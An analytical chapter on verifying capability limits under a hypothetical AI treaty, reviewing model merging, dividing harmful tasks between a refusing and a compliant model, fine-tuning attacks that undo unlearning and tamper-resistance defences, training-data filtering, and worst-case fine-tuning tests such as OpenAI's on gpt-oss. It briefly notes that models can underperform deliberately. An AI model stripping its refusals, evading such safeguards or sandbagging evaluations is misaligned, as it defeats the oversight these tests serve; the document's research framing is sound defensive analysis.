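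In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged a Japanese-language model with two English mathematics models, all made from Mistral 7B. They tested the result on 250 school-level problems in Japanese and counted an answer as correct only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the shared base | 2.0% |
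| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| First mathematics parent | 18.4% |
| Second mathematics parent | 30.0% |
| Merged model | 52.0% |

If this were test T, all three original models would pass inspection under the 50% limit, but the model merged from them would violate the treaty. A second version of the merged model, which also passed the text through some of the Japanese model's layers, reached 55.2%.

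The mathematics parent models were good at mathematics but poor at Japanese, and the Japanese parent was the reverse, so the merged model didn't need to learn any new mathematics. The result is therefore better evidence that merging can combine existing skills than that it can create one from nothing. But a dangerous skill may also be a combination of ordinary ones, and a party could keep each of those in a separate model.

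Akiba and colleagues needed a more elaborate method than plain addition. It drops part of each difference and settles conflicts where the parents change a weight in opposite directions. A search program tried 1,000 settings and scored each on 1,069 other problems. With settings from a public guide, the same method reached 35.2%, a simpler one 4.4%, and stacking layers from different models 0%. An inspector who tried only one standard recipe could have concluded that these parents were harmless.

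The search was still cheap, requiring about a million answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. If each answer was 300 tokens long, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly $100 at the earlier rental price, even if the chips generated text only a tenth as efficiently as they train. Fine-tuning the parent models on the same 1,069 problems gave 43.2% at best.

### When merging fails

Newer work confirms that merging models can combine their skills, but with losses. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) merged three versions of Meta's Llama 2 that specialised in mathematics, science and programming. The model they merged by task arithmetic averaged 41.6% over the three subjects, while the best specialist averaged 38.4%. It beat the mathematics specialist at mathematics (68.4% against 63.6%) but did worse than the science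 and programming specialists in their own subjects.

Jin and colleagues mostly failed in their second case, which was to add a general model's ability to answer science questions in nine languages to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. Task arithmetic raised the math model's average score from 12.3% to only 13.4%. Their own method, which transfers only the weights whose outputs differ most between the two models on science questions, reached 16.0%, and light fine-tuning afterwards raised that to 19.2%. The general model scored 25.5%. They attribute the weak transfer to Qwen2.5-Math's long mathematics training, which moved its weights far from the general model's.

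The size of this failure is hard to judge. The questions come from GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, so guessing would score about 25%. Even the general model hardly did better than that, and the scores may partly measure whether a model gave a usable answer.

Merging can also work when the parents' weights are far apart. The Japanese parent in the earlier merger had been trained on an extra 100 billion tokens, and the search still found settings that worked. Adding weights requires parents with the same architecture, and it works best when they come from one base and have changed little since. A party that wants to merge its models later can therefore make all its specialists from one base with light fine-tuning.

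### Models that pass one at a time

Two models can also work together without either being modified. Suppose a task has two steps, and model A gets the first right 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, while model B does the reverse. If the steps are independent, each model alone completes the task in 9% of attempts. A scaffold that gives each step to the better model completes it in 81%. Both models would pass inspection under the treaty, and each one's hash would still match afterwards.

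Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that someone can get further with a harmful task by dividing it between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that will comply than by using either alone. The capable model helps because it receives only the parts that look harmless. In their experiments, which included harmful code and manipulative messages, combinations succeeded at much higher rates than the individual models. They conclude that testing models one by one is inadequate.

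A treaty party can remove the refusals from its own models, so combining models matters more when the capable model belongs to someone else, who guards its weights and trains it to refuse. The party then needs only ordinary customer access to that model.

Low scores for every model on a list therefore don't imply that the models would score low in combination. A party with ten declared models has 45 possible pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more, and each group could divide the work in different ways. The inspector could start with the most promising pairs, but the model that would supply the missing capability may not be on the party's list.

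### Testing the whole system

A drafter could reply that the clause should apply to complete systems. The party would declare the weights together with the scaffold, tools, partner models and token budget, and the inspectors would test that package. Two papers give good reasons to test whole systems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* notes that people read a benchmark score as a fact about the model, about progress on the benchmark or about the whole agent, and argues that only the last reading is well defined. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated, because the scaffold limits the available ways of solving a problem and the model determines how well it uses them.

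A company that sells one product is right to test the model and its scaffold together. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* likewise allows evaluators to treat the scaffold as part of a deployed system, but advises them to try several scaffolds if they want to know about the model itself. A secure enclave could hash the scaffold's code along with the weights, although the content behind a web search tool would still change from day to day.

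The treaty is about what a party could do, though, and the list of systems a party could build has no natural end. Twenty tools that can each be on or off already give about a million combinations. A prompt can be any text and a scaffold can be any program, including one that a stronger model writes the day after the inspection. The clause could forbid every system that inspectors haven't approved, but that would be a rule about use, and enforcing it would require monitoring everything the party runs as well as testing.

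A limit on reachable capability, R(M,B), handles this better because it defines the systems it covers by a budget, B, instead of a list. Drafters would have to count tokens as well as training compute in B. Inspectors would do better to report the score at several token budgets than at one, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for evaluations generally.

The rule on partner models would need care. If a scaffold may pass every question to a stronger model, even a file of random numbers in place of the snapshot will score well, so the score won't measure the snapshot's ability. But excluding partners altogether would miss the pair that scores 81%. A sensible compromise might be to count a partner only when the pair does clearly better than the partner alone. Even then, R could rise whenever anyone releases a better partner model, with the snapshot and budget unchanged, so an estimate of R would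 need a date and a list of the models available at the time.

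## Models built to lack a skill and stay without it

The argument against certifying absence depends on someone being able to add the skill cheaply. A model that stayed below 50% on T no matter how anyone spent $50,000 on it would be a counterexample, and an inspector who knew this could certify that the skill was absent for that budget. Developers have tried to build such a model by suppressing knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning, by training the model to resist later modification, and by leaving the subject out of the training data.

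Most tests of these methods measure factual knowledge. One widely used test consists of four-option questions that experts wrote as harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing scores 25%, so a developer who wants a model to know nothing about a subject aims for that score.

### Suppressing what a model has learned

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further on two collections of text. On text about the unwanted subject, the training scrambles the signals that pass between the model's layers, for example by pushing them towards random noise. On other text, it keeps the signals close to what they were. If this works, the model does no better than chance on the unwanted subject and stays useful for everything else.

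The scrambling seems to leave much of the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit breaking, which had resisted tampering better than other methods in an earlier comparison. After the model was fine-tuned on ordinary text unrelated to biology, its suppressed biology knowledge soon returned. That text can hardly have taught it the biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

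*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites work in which rephrasing a question was enough to recover suppressed information. According to Casper and colleagues, even the leading unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a small batch of examples.

An unlearned model is therefore much like a model that refuses, except that an inspector has no refusals to count.

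### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed a method called TAR to make the suppression last. They first applied unlearning to a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, then put it through 750 rounds of a second kind of training. In each round, the program fine-tunes copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how much of the unwanted knowledge the copies regain. It then adjusts the original so that future copies will regain less. In simplified form, the training minimises:

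a × (knowledge regained by the attacked copies) + b × (damage to general ability)

The constants a and b set the balance between the two aims. Without the second term, the developer could just overwrite the weights with noise, leaving a useless model that would need extensive training to learn anything.

The results depended on how Tamirisa and colleagues measured regained knowledge. With one measure, the model learned to disrupt only the beginning of a simulated attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding the model for leaving the attacked copies as uncertain as possible about the next word worked better.

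They then tested the finished model against 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. These are the results for biosecurity:

| Model | General knowledge | Biosecurity before attack | Biosecurity after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Unlearning only (a method called RMU) | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Fine-tuning restored almost all of the removed skill when models were protected by unlearning alone, while TAR mostly prevented this. However, TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points across biosecurity, chemistry and computer security.

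An inspector also needs the highest score after an attack, not the average, because R is the best result anyone could get. If 25 attacks left the model at 34% and one restored it to 65%, the average would be 35.2%, as in the table. Those individual scores are invented, but Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR resisted some kinds of attack less well than others.

### Running the same attacks again

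Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The version of the TAR paper they worked from claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests with 28 attackers. The revised version claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" and lists 26 attackers.

Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's released model, running each five times with different random seeds. TAR's developers had reported that two of the three failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score back to about 45%. In the repeat runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still declined over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples, but the best of five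 repeat runs could make it nearly as compliant as the original model.

The format of a test's questions can also hide a model's knowledge. An early release of the TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity in the standard question format and over 45% in another. TAR's developers fixed this in a second release, but that model would be hard to sell. It often produced garbled text in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also scored 4.8% on the school-level word problems of GSM8K and 21.1% on a programming test, while the undefended model scored 74.4% and 54.7%.

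Qi and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims as makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't imply that nobody can open it. A durability claim of this kind would be a claim about R(M,B), with the budget corresponding to the tools and the 15 minutes.

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav re-tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They got the defended models to comply with 16% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the test.

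Developers often report that their defences survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that the best resistance confirmed by other researchers lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Most tests cover only fine-tuning, so nobody knows how well these defences would resist an attacker who used merging or distillation.

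Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Under a clause with a $50,000 budget, a defence that adds tens of dollars to the cost changes almost nothing. It may still be worth having because honest users can accidentally remove a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for their own purposes.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

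O'Brien and colleagues tried the third approach at a larger scale than earlier open studies. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and compared models trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text.

Their filter has two stages. A simple program first searches each document for terms from a list covering the unwanted area of biology. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judges the rest. This second stage used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. The whole run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 at $3 per GPU-hour.

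The strictest filter skips the second stage and drops every document that the word search flags, including a lot of harmless biology. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training data. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount. They saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

A model that knew no biology could get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest answer, which is close to the imaginary treaty's 50% line. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format.

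#### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips and cost roughly $100 at the same rental price. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training on that much text takes 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/1,800 of the compute used in the original training.

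The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, having withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text had undone circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas circuit breaking had only hidden it.

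One kind of attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by altering the signals inside the model. It failed in the harder format, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than biology. They also mixed false biology into the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

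Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the chips, code and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost, so O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. They expect good training data to be harder to get. The collection they used contained 24,453 documents, and its makers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

The models were also small and fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original biology test. They measured only factual knowledge, and they acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

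#### An ignorant model with a book

O'Brien and colleagues themselves found a clear weakness in filtering. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt, as in the earlier textbook example.

Circuit breaking complemented filtering here, because a model with both defences couldn't use the summary either. But fine-tuning weakened that protection, and none of the defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

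It's unclear how much the model helps in this situation. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model. Their questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary, so the model had little to add. A real project, though, might need hundreds of facts from papers that the user doesn't know exist. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers on the web, and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

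If this is true, a filtered model with a search engine would be less useful than an unfiltered one with the same search engine, but more useful than one would expect from its closed-book score. Before crediting a party for filtering, an inspector should therefore test the model with a search tool.

### Filters that made little difference

OpenAI used a much milder filter on gpt-oss, its open-weight model, removing some hazardous material and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To check the effect of the cut, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general ability but no such cut. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

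Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut had no substantial effect. They also suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That seems reasonable, since a model that already knows the subject has less to gain from the missing half. But if so, we can infer little from the finding about a model that never saw the subject.

Halving the biology data is a weak form of filtering, because a model can still learn the subject from the half that remains. The two models probably differed in other ways too. The result is good evidence that weak filtering achieves little, but not that thorough filtering would also fail.

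Rathi and Radford (2026) were more thorough. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. This suppressed medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Their largest filtered models were only as good at medicine as unfiltered models trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. They call this a 7,000-fold compute slowdown, which is compute-equivalent gain in reverse.

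The effect also grew with model size, across models spanning two orders of magnitude, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to filter a leading model's training data. But the 7,000 figure measures how far behind a filtered model starts. Catching up wouldn't necessarily take 7,000 times as much fine-tuning, because the model has already learned to read and reason from the rest of its training data.

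The results are less encouraging for biological foundation models, which train on biological data, such as genetic sequences, instead of ordinary text. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested a model whose developers had left certain viral data out of its training. Fine-tuning recovered the excluded knowledge quickly in some cases and much less readily in others. They conclude that filtering alone isn't a sufficient safeguard.

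Casper and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. Filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes only a niche topic. A likely reason is that if the training data still covers closely related topics, the model has most of the prerequisites and needs to learn only the last step.

### What the party keeps

Filtering training data creates a problem under a treaty that it doesn't create for a company publishing its weights, because the party doing the filtering may want to cheat. To leave a subject out, a party first has to find the documents about it, so it ends up with a sorted collection of the material a model would need to learn the subject. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents they had removed, as a precaution. A party that wanted to cheat would keep its own, and the difficulty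 of gathering data, which holds back an outsider, would almost disappear. It might even have an unfiltered copy of the model.

The party would still have to pay for chips. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example trained on 15 trillion tokens for $13 million. If the filter had removed 8.4% of the text, training on everything it removed would take about 1.3 trillion tokens and cost $1.1 million. This rough upper estimate assumes that the removed documents are of average length and that a model learns as well from them later as it would have at the start. The party could probably manage with far less, because a strict word search removes many documents unrelated to the dangerous part of the subject.

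So filtering might raise the cost of adding a skill from $10,000 to as much as $1.1 million. At the upper end, the model would satisfy a clause with a $50,000 budget, but a government could easily pay to undo the filter. It might have more trouble hiding the work. The full run would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A thorough filter could therefore make a compute rule more useful, because a modification that would otherwise fall below the rule's threshold would then exceed it.

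*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an alternative called knowledge localisation. During training, the developer confines the unwanted subject to a designated part of the weights, which can later be removed. This method is less sensitive to labelling mistakes than filtering. In one study that the paper cites, it still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, a situation in which filtering fails. It could suit a company that wants to publish a safer version of its model. Under a treaty it would be nearly useless on its own, because a party could save the removed part and restore it after the inspection.

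### Facts, habits and hacking

Filtering works better for some skills than for others. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with studies that filtered out toxic text, which didn't reliably make models harder to turn toxic again. Some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, meaning a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. A model can learn precise scientific facts only from the few documents that contain them, but it can pick up rudeness from almost anything because rudeness requires no such facts. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the experiments so far.

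A skill is therefore a good candidate for filtering if it depends on many precise facts that appear in few documents and that a model couldn't work out from the rest of its training data. Filtering also works better if the user can't paste the facts into the prompt. Specialised areas of biology and chemistry come closest to meeting these conditions, particularly where much of the knowledge is hard to find in writing. In these areas, a thorough filter could plausibly keep R low for people without expert help, at least in text models.

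Hacking, the skill that T measures, is a much worse candidate for filtering. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of entangled skills for which the value of filtering is an open question. Network attackers and defenders both need to understand programming, operating systems and network protocols.

If a filter removed guides to breaking into computers but kept ordinary programming, the model would still have nearly all the prerequisites for learning to break in. If those prerequisites save as much training here as they did in the multiplication experiment, a little fine-tuning could make up for the missing guides. Removing the prerequisites as well would work better, but few developers would accept a model that can't program. Filtering by token instead of by document helps when the dangerous sentences are separate from the useful ones, but it can't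 help much when a single sentence explains both how a flaw works and how to fix it.

Reinforcement learning can also restore a skill that was filtered out of the training data, because it needs no documents about the skill, only a model that succeeds occasionally and a way to check its attempts. A simulated network can automatically check thousands of intrusion attempts a day, while a biology experiment can take days of laboratory work, so a model can practise hacking far more often. Even if filters removed hacking and virology from the training data equally well, hacking would probably be easier to restore.

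In TAR's computer security tests, the undefended model scored 46.4%, and the defended one averaged 28.6% after the attacks. But the tests were multiple-choice questions about facts, and a model can fail them and still be able to program, use tools and learn from failed attempts. If the party in the treaty says it filtered hacking out of its training data, the inspectors have little reason to believe that R is low until they have tried to raise the score themselves.

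## Estimating headroom by fine-tuning tests

Inspectors can estimate how far a snapshot's score could rise by trying to raise it themselves. They take copies of the declared model, spend a stated amount on fine-tuning them to improve at T, and record the best score they reach. Subtracting the declared model's original score gives an estimate of the headroom. The UK AI Security Institute notes that auditors with full access to a model can estimate the worst case more rigorously than those who test only its inputs and outputs.

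### Running the test

The inspectors first have to decide whose efforts they are imitating. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of people who might misuse a published model. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and don't change the weights. Skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and chips comparable to those of the model's original developer.

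A treaty between states has to assume the last kind of adversary. A regulator licensing an open release can't treat the groups separately because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

The inspectors then write down the budget, component by component. They also need training material that resembles T but contains none of its questions, because a copy that has memorised the answers would score well without having the skill. For hacking, they could train on one set of exercises and keep another set for the final test.

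Testers try several fine-tuning methods at each level of spending and plot the best score so far against the total spent. The curve never falls, because someone with $10,000 can always use the method that cost $100.

Picking the highest-scoring of many copies tends to overstate its ability, so the inspectors have to correct for this. Suppose they make 20 modified copies, each with a true success rate of 48%, and test them on the 100 tasks in T. Chance alone will give the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the highest of the 20 will typically be about 57%. The inspectors would then accuse the party of crossing a 50% line that none of the copies had really crossed. They can avoid this error by testing the best copy again on fresh tasks.

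The last step is to compare the result with what other available models can do. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring a new open model against existing tools and proprietary models, and say most evaluations still don't do this systematically. For a treaty, the comparison shows how much the party gains from having this snapshot instead of one anyone can download.

A successful test also creates a model that the treaty forbids. The clause would need an exemption for the inspectors' copies, and both sides would have to watch the inspectors delete them. If the party's staff can see the work, they learn which method raised the score to 58%. That is a good reason to run the test in a data centre that both sides trust and to keep the training recipe from the party.

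### Why a low result depends on the testers

If a high score holds up on fresh tasks, the reachable capability R is at least about that high, but a low score shows only that the inspectors' own methods failed within that budget.

The score of a fine-tuned copy, like that of an ordinary test, is a lower bound on R, though usually a higher one. Tse and colleagues write that ordinary tests can only give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, but their claim that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" is wrong if taken literally.

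Testers could defend a weaker claim, that attackers will probably fail to raise the score if a team much better equipped than any likely attacker has failed. This claim rests on a judgement about how the testers compare with the attackers, and it works best when a leading developer tests a model that it plans to publish. Under a treaty, the inspectors may well be weaker than the party they inspect, which built the model, still has the training data and code, and can wait for better methods.

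Even a strong team can't try everything. Casper and colleagues list the ways a fine-tuning attack can vary, including the learning rate, the number of steps, the training algorithm and the data, and say nobody yet knows which combinations a tester needs and which are redundant. Testing every combination of five learning rates, four datasets, three algorithms and five random seeds takes 300 runs. At $9 a run, as in the small example earlier, that costs $2,700, and at $1 million a run it costs $300 million. So the inspectors will usually have tried the fewest variants at the expensive end of their curve, where a reassuring result would matter most.

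One remedy would be for the parties to test the inspectors on practice models with hidden skills, like the password-locked models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained. If the inspectors recover 59 out of 59 skills, the parties can be 95% confident that the inspectors find at least 95% of the skills hidden in that way, because inspectors with a 95% success rate would have only a 5% chance of recovering all 59. This test wouldn't measure how well the inspectors can teach a model a skill it lacks, so the parties would need other practice models for that. Developers and models can also underperform deliberately, which would make any estimate of headroom too low.

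### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example comes from Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, published in August 2025 along with the open-weight model gpt-oss. To learn how dangerous the model could become in other people's hands, they fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used a nearly finished copy of the larger version, which has about 120 billion parameters.

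Their imagined adversary knows machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. At the rental price used earlier, $1 million buys about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well above the limit on further training in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A compute rule might therefore catch this adversary, but not the party that spends $10,000.

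Wallace and colleagues imitated it using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its scores on general tests. Then they trained separate versions for biology and hacking.

They judged the results mainly against o3, a proprietary OpenAI model. OpenAI's safety framework has a "High" level for capabilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and the company had already decided that o3 was below that level in both subjects. If the modified gpt-oss also stayed below o3, publishing gpt-oss would presumably not make a High capability available to everyone.

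#### Biology

The biology version was trained to use a web browser while reasoning, and was also trained on specialist material. Its scores rose substantially on many of the tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing questions.

One test asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model did better than the human experts, who scored roughly 20%. An inspector who recorded only the zero would have been badly misled, even though much of the headroom was knowledge the model already had.

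The modified model was weaker at practical work. It fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after extra training for that task. Taking the most common of many answers didn't help on the one test where the paper reports trying it.

It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down, but did worse on the other three internal tests. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with browsing.

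On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the best open and proprietary models on the tacit knowledge test came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A model can therefore add little to what is already available and still be close to expert level on a test of a worrying capability.

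Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so they compared the best performance they could get from one model with roughly the ordinary performance of the rest. This probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion that publishing it added little risk. The comparison also doesn't show how capable the other models could become with fine-tuning.

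#### Hacking

The hacking results matter more for the imaginary treaty, because T measures the same kind of skill. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hidden-string exercises and kept a set of professional-level exercises for the final test. The score on that set rose slightly, but within the error bars, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a sequence of steps, and every model scored 0% without hints.

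They give plausible reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused these exercises, so removing refusals made no difference. Browsing helped little because the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs, and what it found helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with hacking itself. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills.

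Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts or choosing among several possible next steps did no better, adding at most four percentage points. Giving the model more attempts helped, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. Someone looking for flaws in publicly available code could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

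This is the best evidence so far that hacking headroom can be small even when the assumed adversary has a seven-figure budget. It also suggests that reinforcement learning won't always improve a model at hacking just because a program can check the attempts. But OpenAI had already made many of the easy gains before the test began. A party that wants a low score on T would leave its declared model undertrained, and we can infer little about such a model from the small gain for gpt-oss.

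The result is also over a year old. McFadyen and colleagues later found that ten newer models were still improving on similar exercises at 50 million tokens per run, which suggests that extra attempts and longer runs help newer models more.

#### What the testers may have missed

Wallace and colleagues say they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were fairly small and left gaps. The hacking set had many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had improved results with software that divides the work among several copies of a model. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed before the original training. Addressing any of these limitations could have raised the scores, and a government would be able to address all of them.

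The scores were also noisy, especially for hacking, and some tests had error bars several percentage points wide. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a dangerous task, so a good score doesn't show that the model could help someone complete the whole task.

OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to publish. The study seems candid, since it reports gains as well as failures and involved outside testers in biology. But a developer that hopes for a low result has less reason to try a fourth method after three have failed, and a treaty party would have even less reason to do so.

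Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each new model only with existing ones. A series of releases, each slightly better than the last, could take open models to the High level without any single release looking important. They recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. A clause with a fixed threshold of 50% automatically includes an absolute measure.

### Has anyone else done it?

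Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. At least one other developer, Thinking Machines, has now described such a test. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says the company fine-tuned its models Inkling and Inkling-Small to bring out their worst-case capabilities, in addition to its ordinary tests and tests by four outside organisations. Like OpenAI, the company mainly asked whether publishing the weights would add to the risk from existing open models. It regarded a reassuring answer as important but insufficient, and also considered whether the models would make harmful skills easier to use.

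Two such tests are not yet standard practice. In their framework, Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages, first giving access to selected security partners and releasing the weights only after safety evaluations.

The published tests are also hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure an attacker's effort in different ways, including tokens, training steps, computing power and human work. Two recent software toolkits apply a fixed set of attacks to any model, but neither covers everything an attacker could do. Casper and colleagues also worry that without common tests, developers will add superficial safeguards that happen to withstand the test in use. Under a treaty, the parties would have to agree on a procedure in advance but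 keep enough of it secret to prevent such safeguards.

### Predicting headroom without the full test

If a treaty forbade four skills and had ten parties that each declared five models, inspectors would need to run 200 headroom tests. At $1 million each, the tests would cost $200 million, and inspectors would have to repeat them as methods improved. A cheap way to predict the results would be very useful, and researchers have tried several approaches that come close to providing one.

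#### When fine-tuning starts to work

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied skills that appear suddenly as models improve. Small models guess at random on some tests, and then at a certain level of general ability the scores start to rise. The researchers found that fine-tuning on the task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that using more examples moves it further. They describe this with two equations:

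score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss on ordinary text, so a better model has a lower L. E is the loss at which the skill starts to appear, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score from guessing, A is how steeply the score rises once the skill appears, and k, α and C are constants the researchers fit to their data.

In a hypothetical example, a snapshot has a loss of 1.90. With 100 examples, E is 1.80, so the snapshot is still too weak and its score stays at guessing level. With 1,000 examples, E is 2.00 and the score rises by 0.10 × A. An inspector who stopped after 100 examples would find no headroom, which is a good reason to distrust a flat curve that ends after only a few examples.

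Snell and colleagues used models with 3 billion parameters to predict when the skill would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion, and they did this well on all four of their tests. They could predict about four times ahead in training compute on two of the tests and about twice ahead on the other two. They also predicted that the skill would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters on a hard programming test where every Llama 2 model scored close to zero, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to check this.

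They wanted to predict how a larger model would do without fine-tuning, whereas an inspector needs to know how a given snapshot would do after it. The inspector could use the same equations to find the number of examples at which E reaches the snapshot's loss, but would first need several earlier versions of the model, which only the party can supply. The equations are also designed to find where improvement begins and are less suited to predicting how far it will go. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, as it would to break into a network.

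#### How many examples a task needs

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to predict how much training data a task requires. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 30 tasks, using between 50 and 5,000 examples. On some tasks, performance improved with only 50 examples. On others, it barely changed until the model had seen much more data, then improved sharply. Tasks with similar scores before fine-tuning could need very different amounts of data, which is further evidence that an inspector can't infer headroom from a model's score before fine-tuning.

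One method predicts how many examples a model would need to learn a task, using only 32 labelled examples and without fine-tuning it. For each example, the method calculates the direction in which training would change the model's weights. The more similar these directions are, the more learning from one example helps with the others, and the fewer examples the model should need. The method worked best with examples the model was least confident about.

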